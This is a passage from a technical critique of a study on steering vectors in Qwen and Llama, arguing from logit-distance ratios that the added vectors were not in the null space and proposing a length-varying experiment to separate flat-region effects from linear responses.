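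When the additional vector was as long as v, it moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering itself did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this is only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under v and under an unrelated random vector. But linear responses would produce such ratios even if the additional vector affected the logits as much as v. Replacing v with an unrelated vector removes one effect and adds another, and if the two effects are perpendicular and equal in size, this moves the logits √2 times as far as either effect alone. The expected ratio is then 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. These long vectors were therefore not even approximately in the null space.

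Classifier scores may also be similar without a linear response. If v moves an activation into a flat region, a short additional vector leaves it there, and the text hardly changes. Lengthening the additional vector while keeping v fixed would distinguish the two explanations. In a flat region, the additional vector would change the text once it was long enough to reach the boundary, whereas under a linear response a vector in the null space would have no effect at any length.
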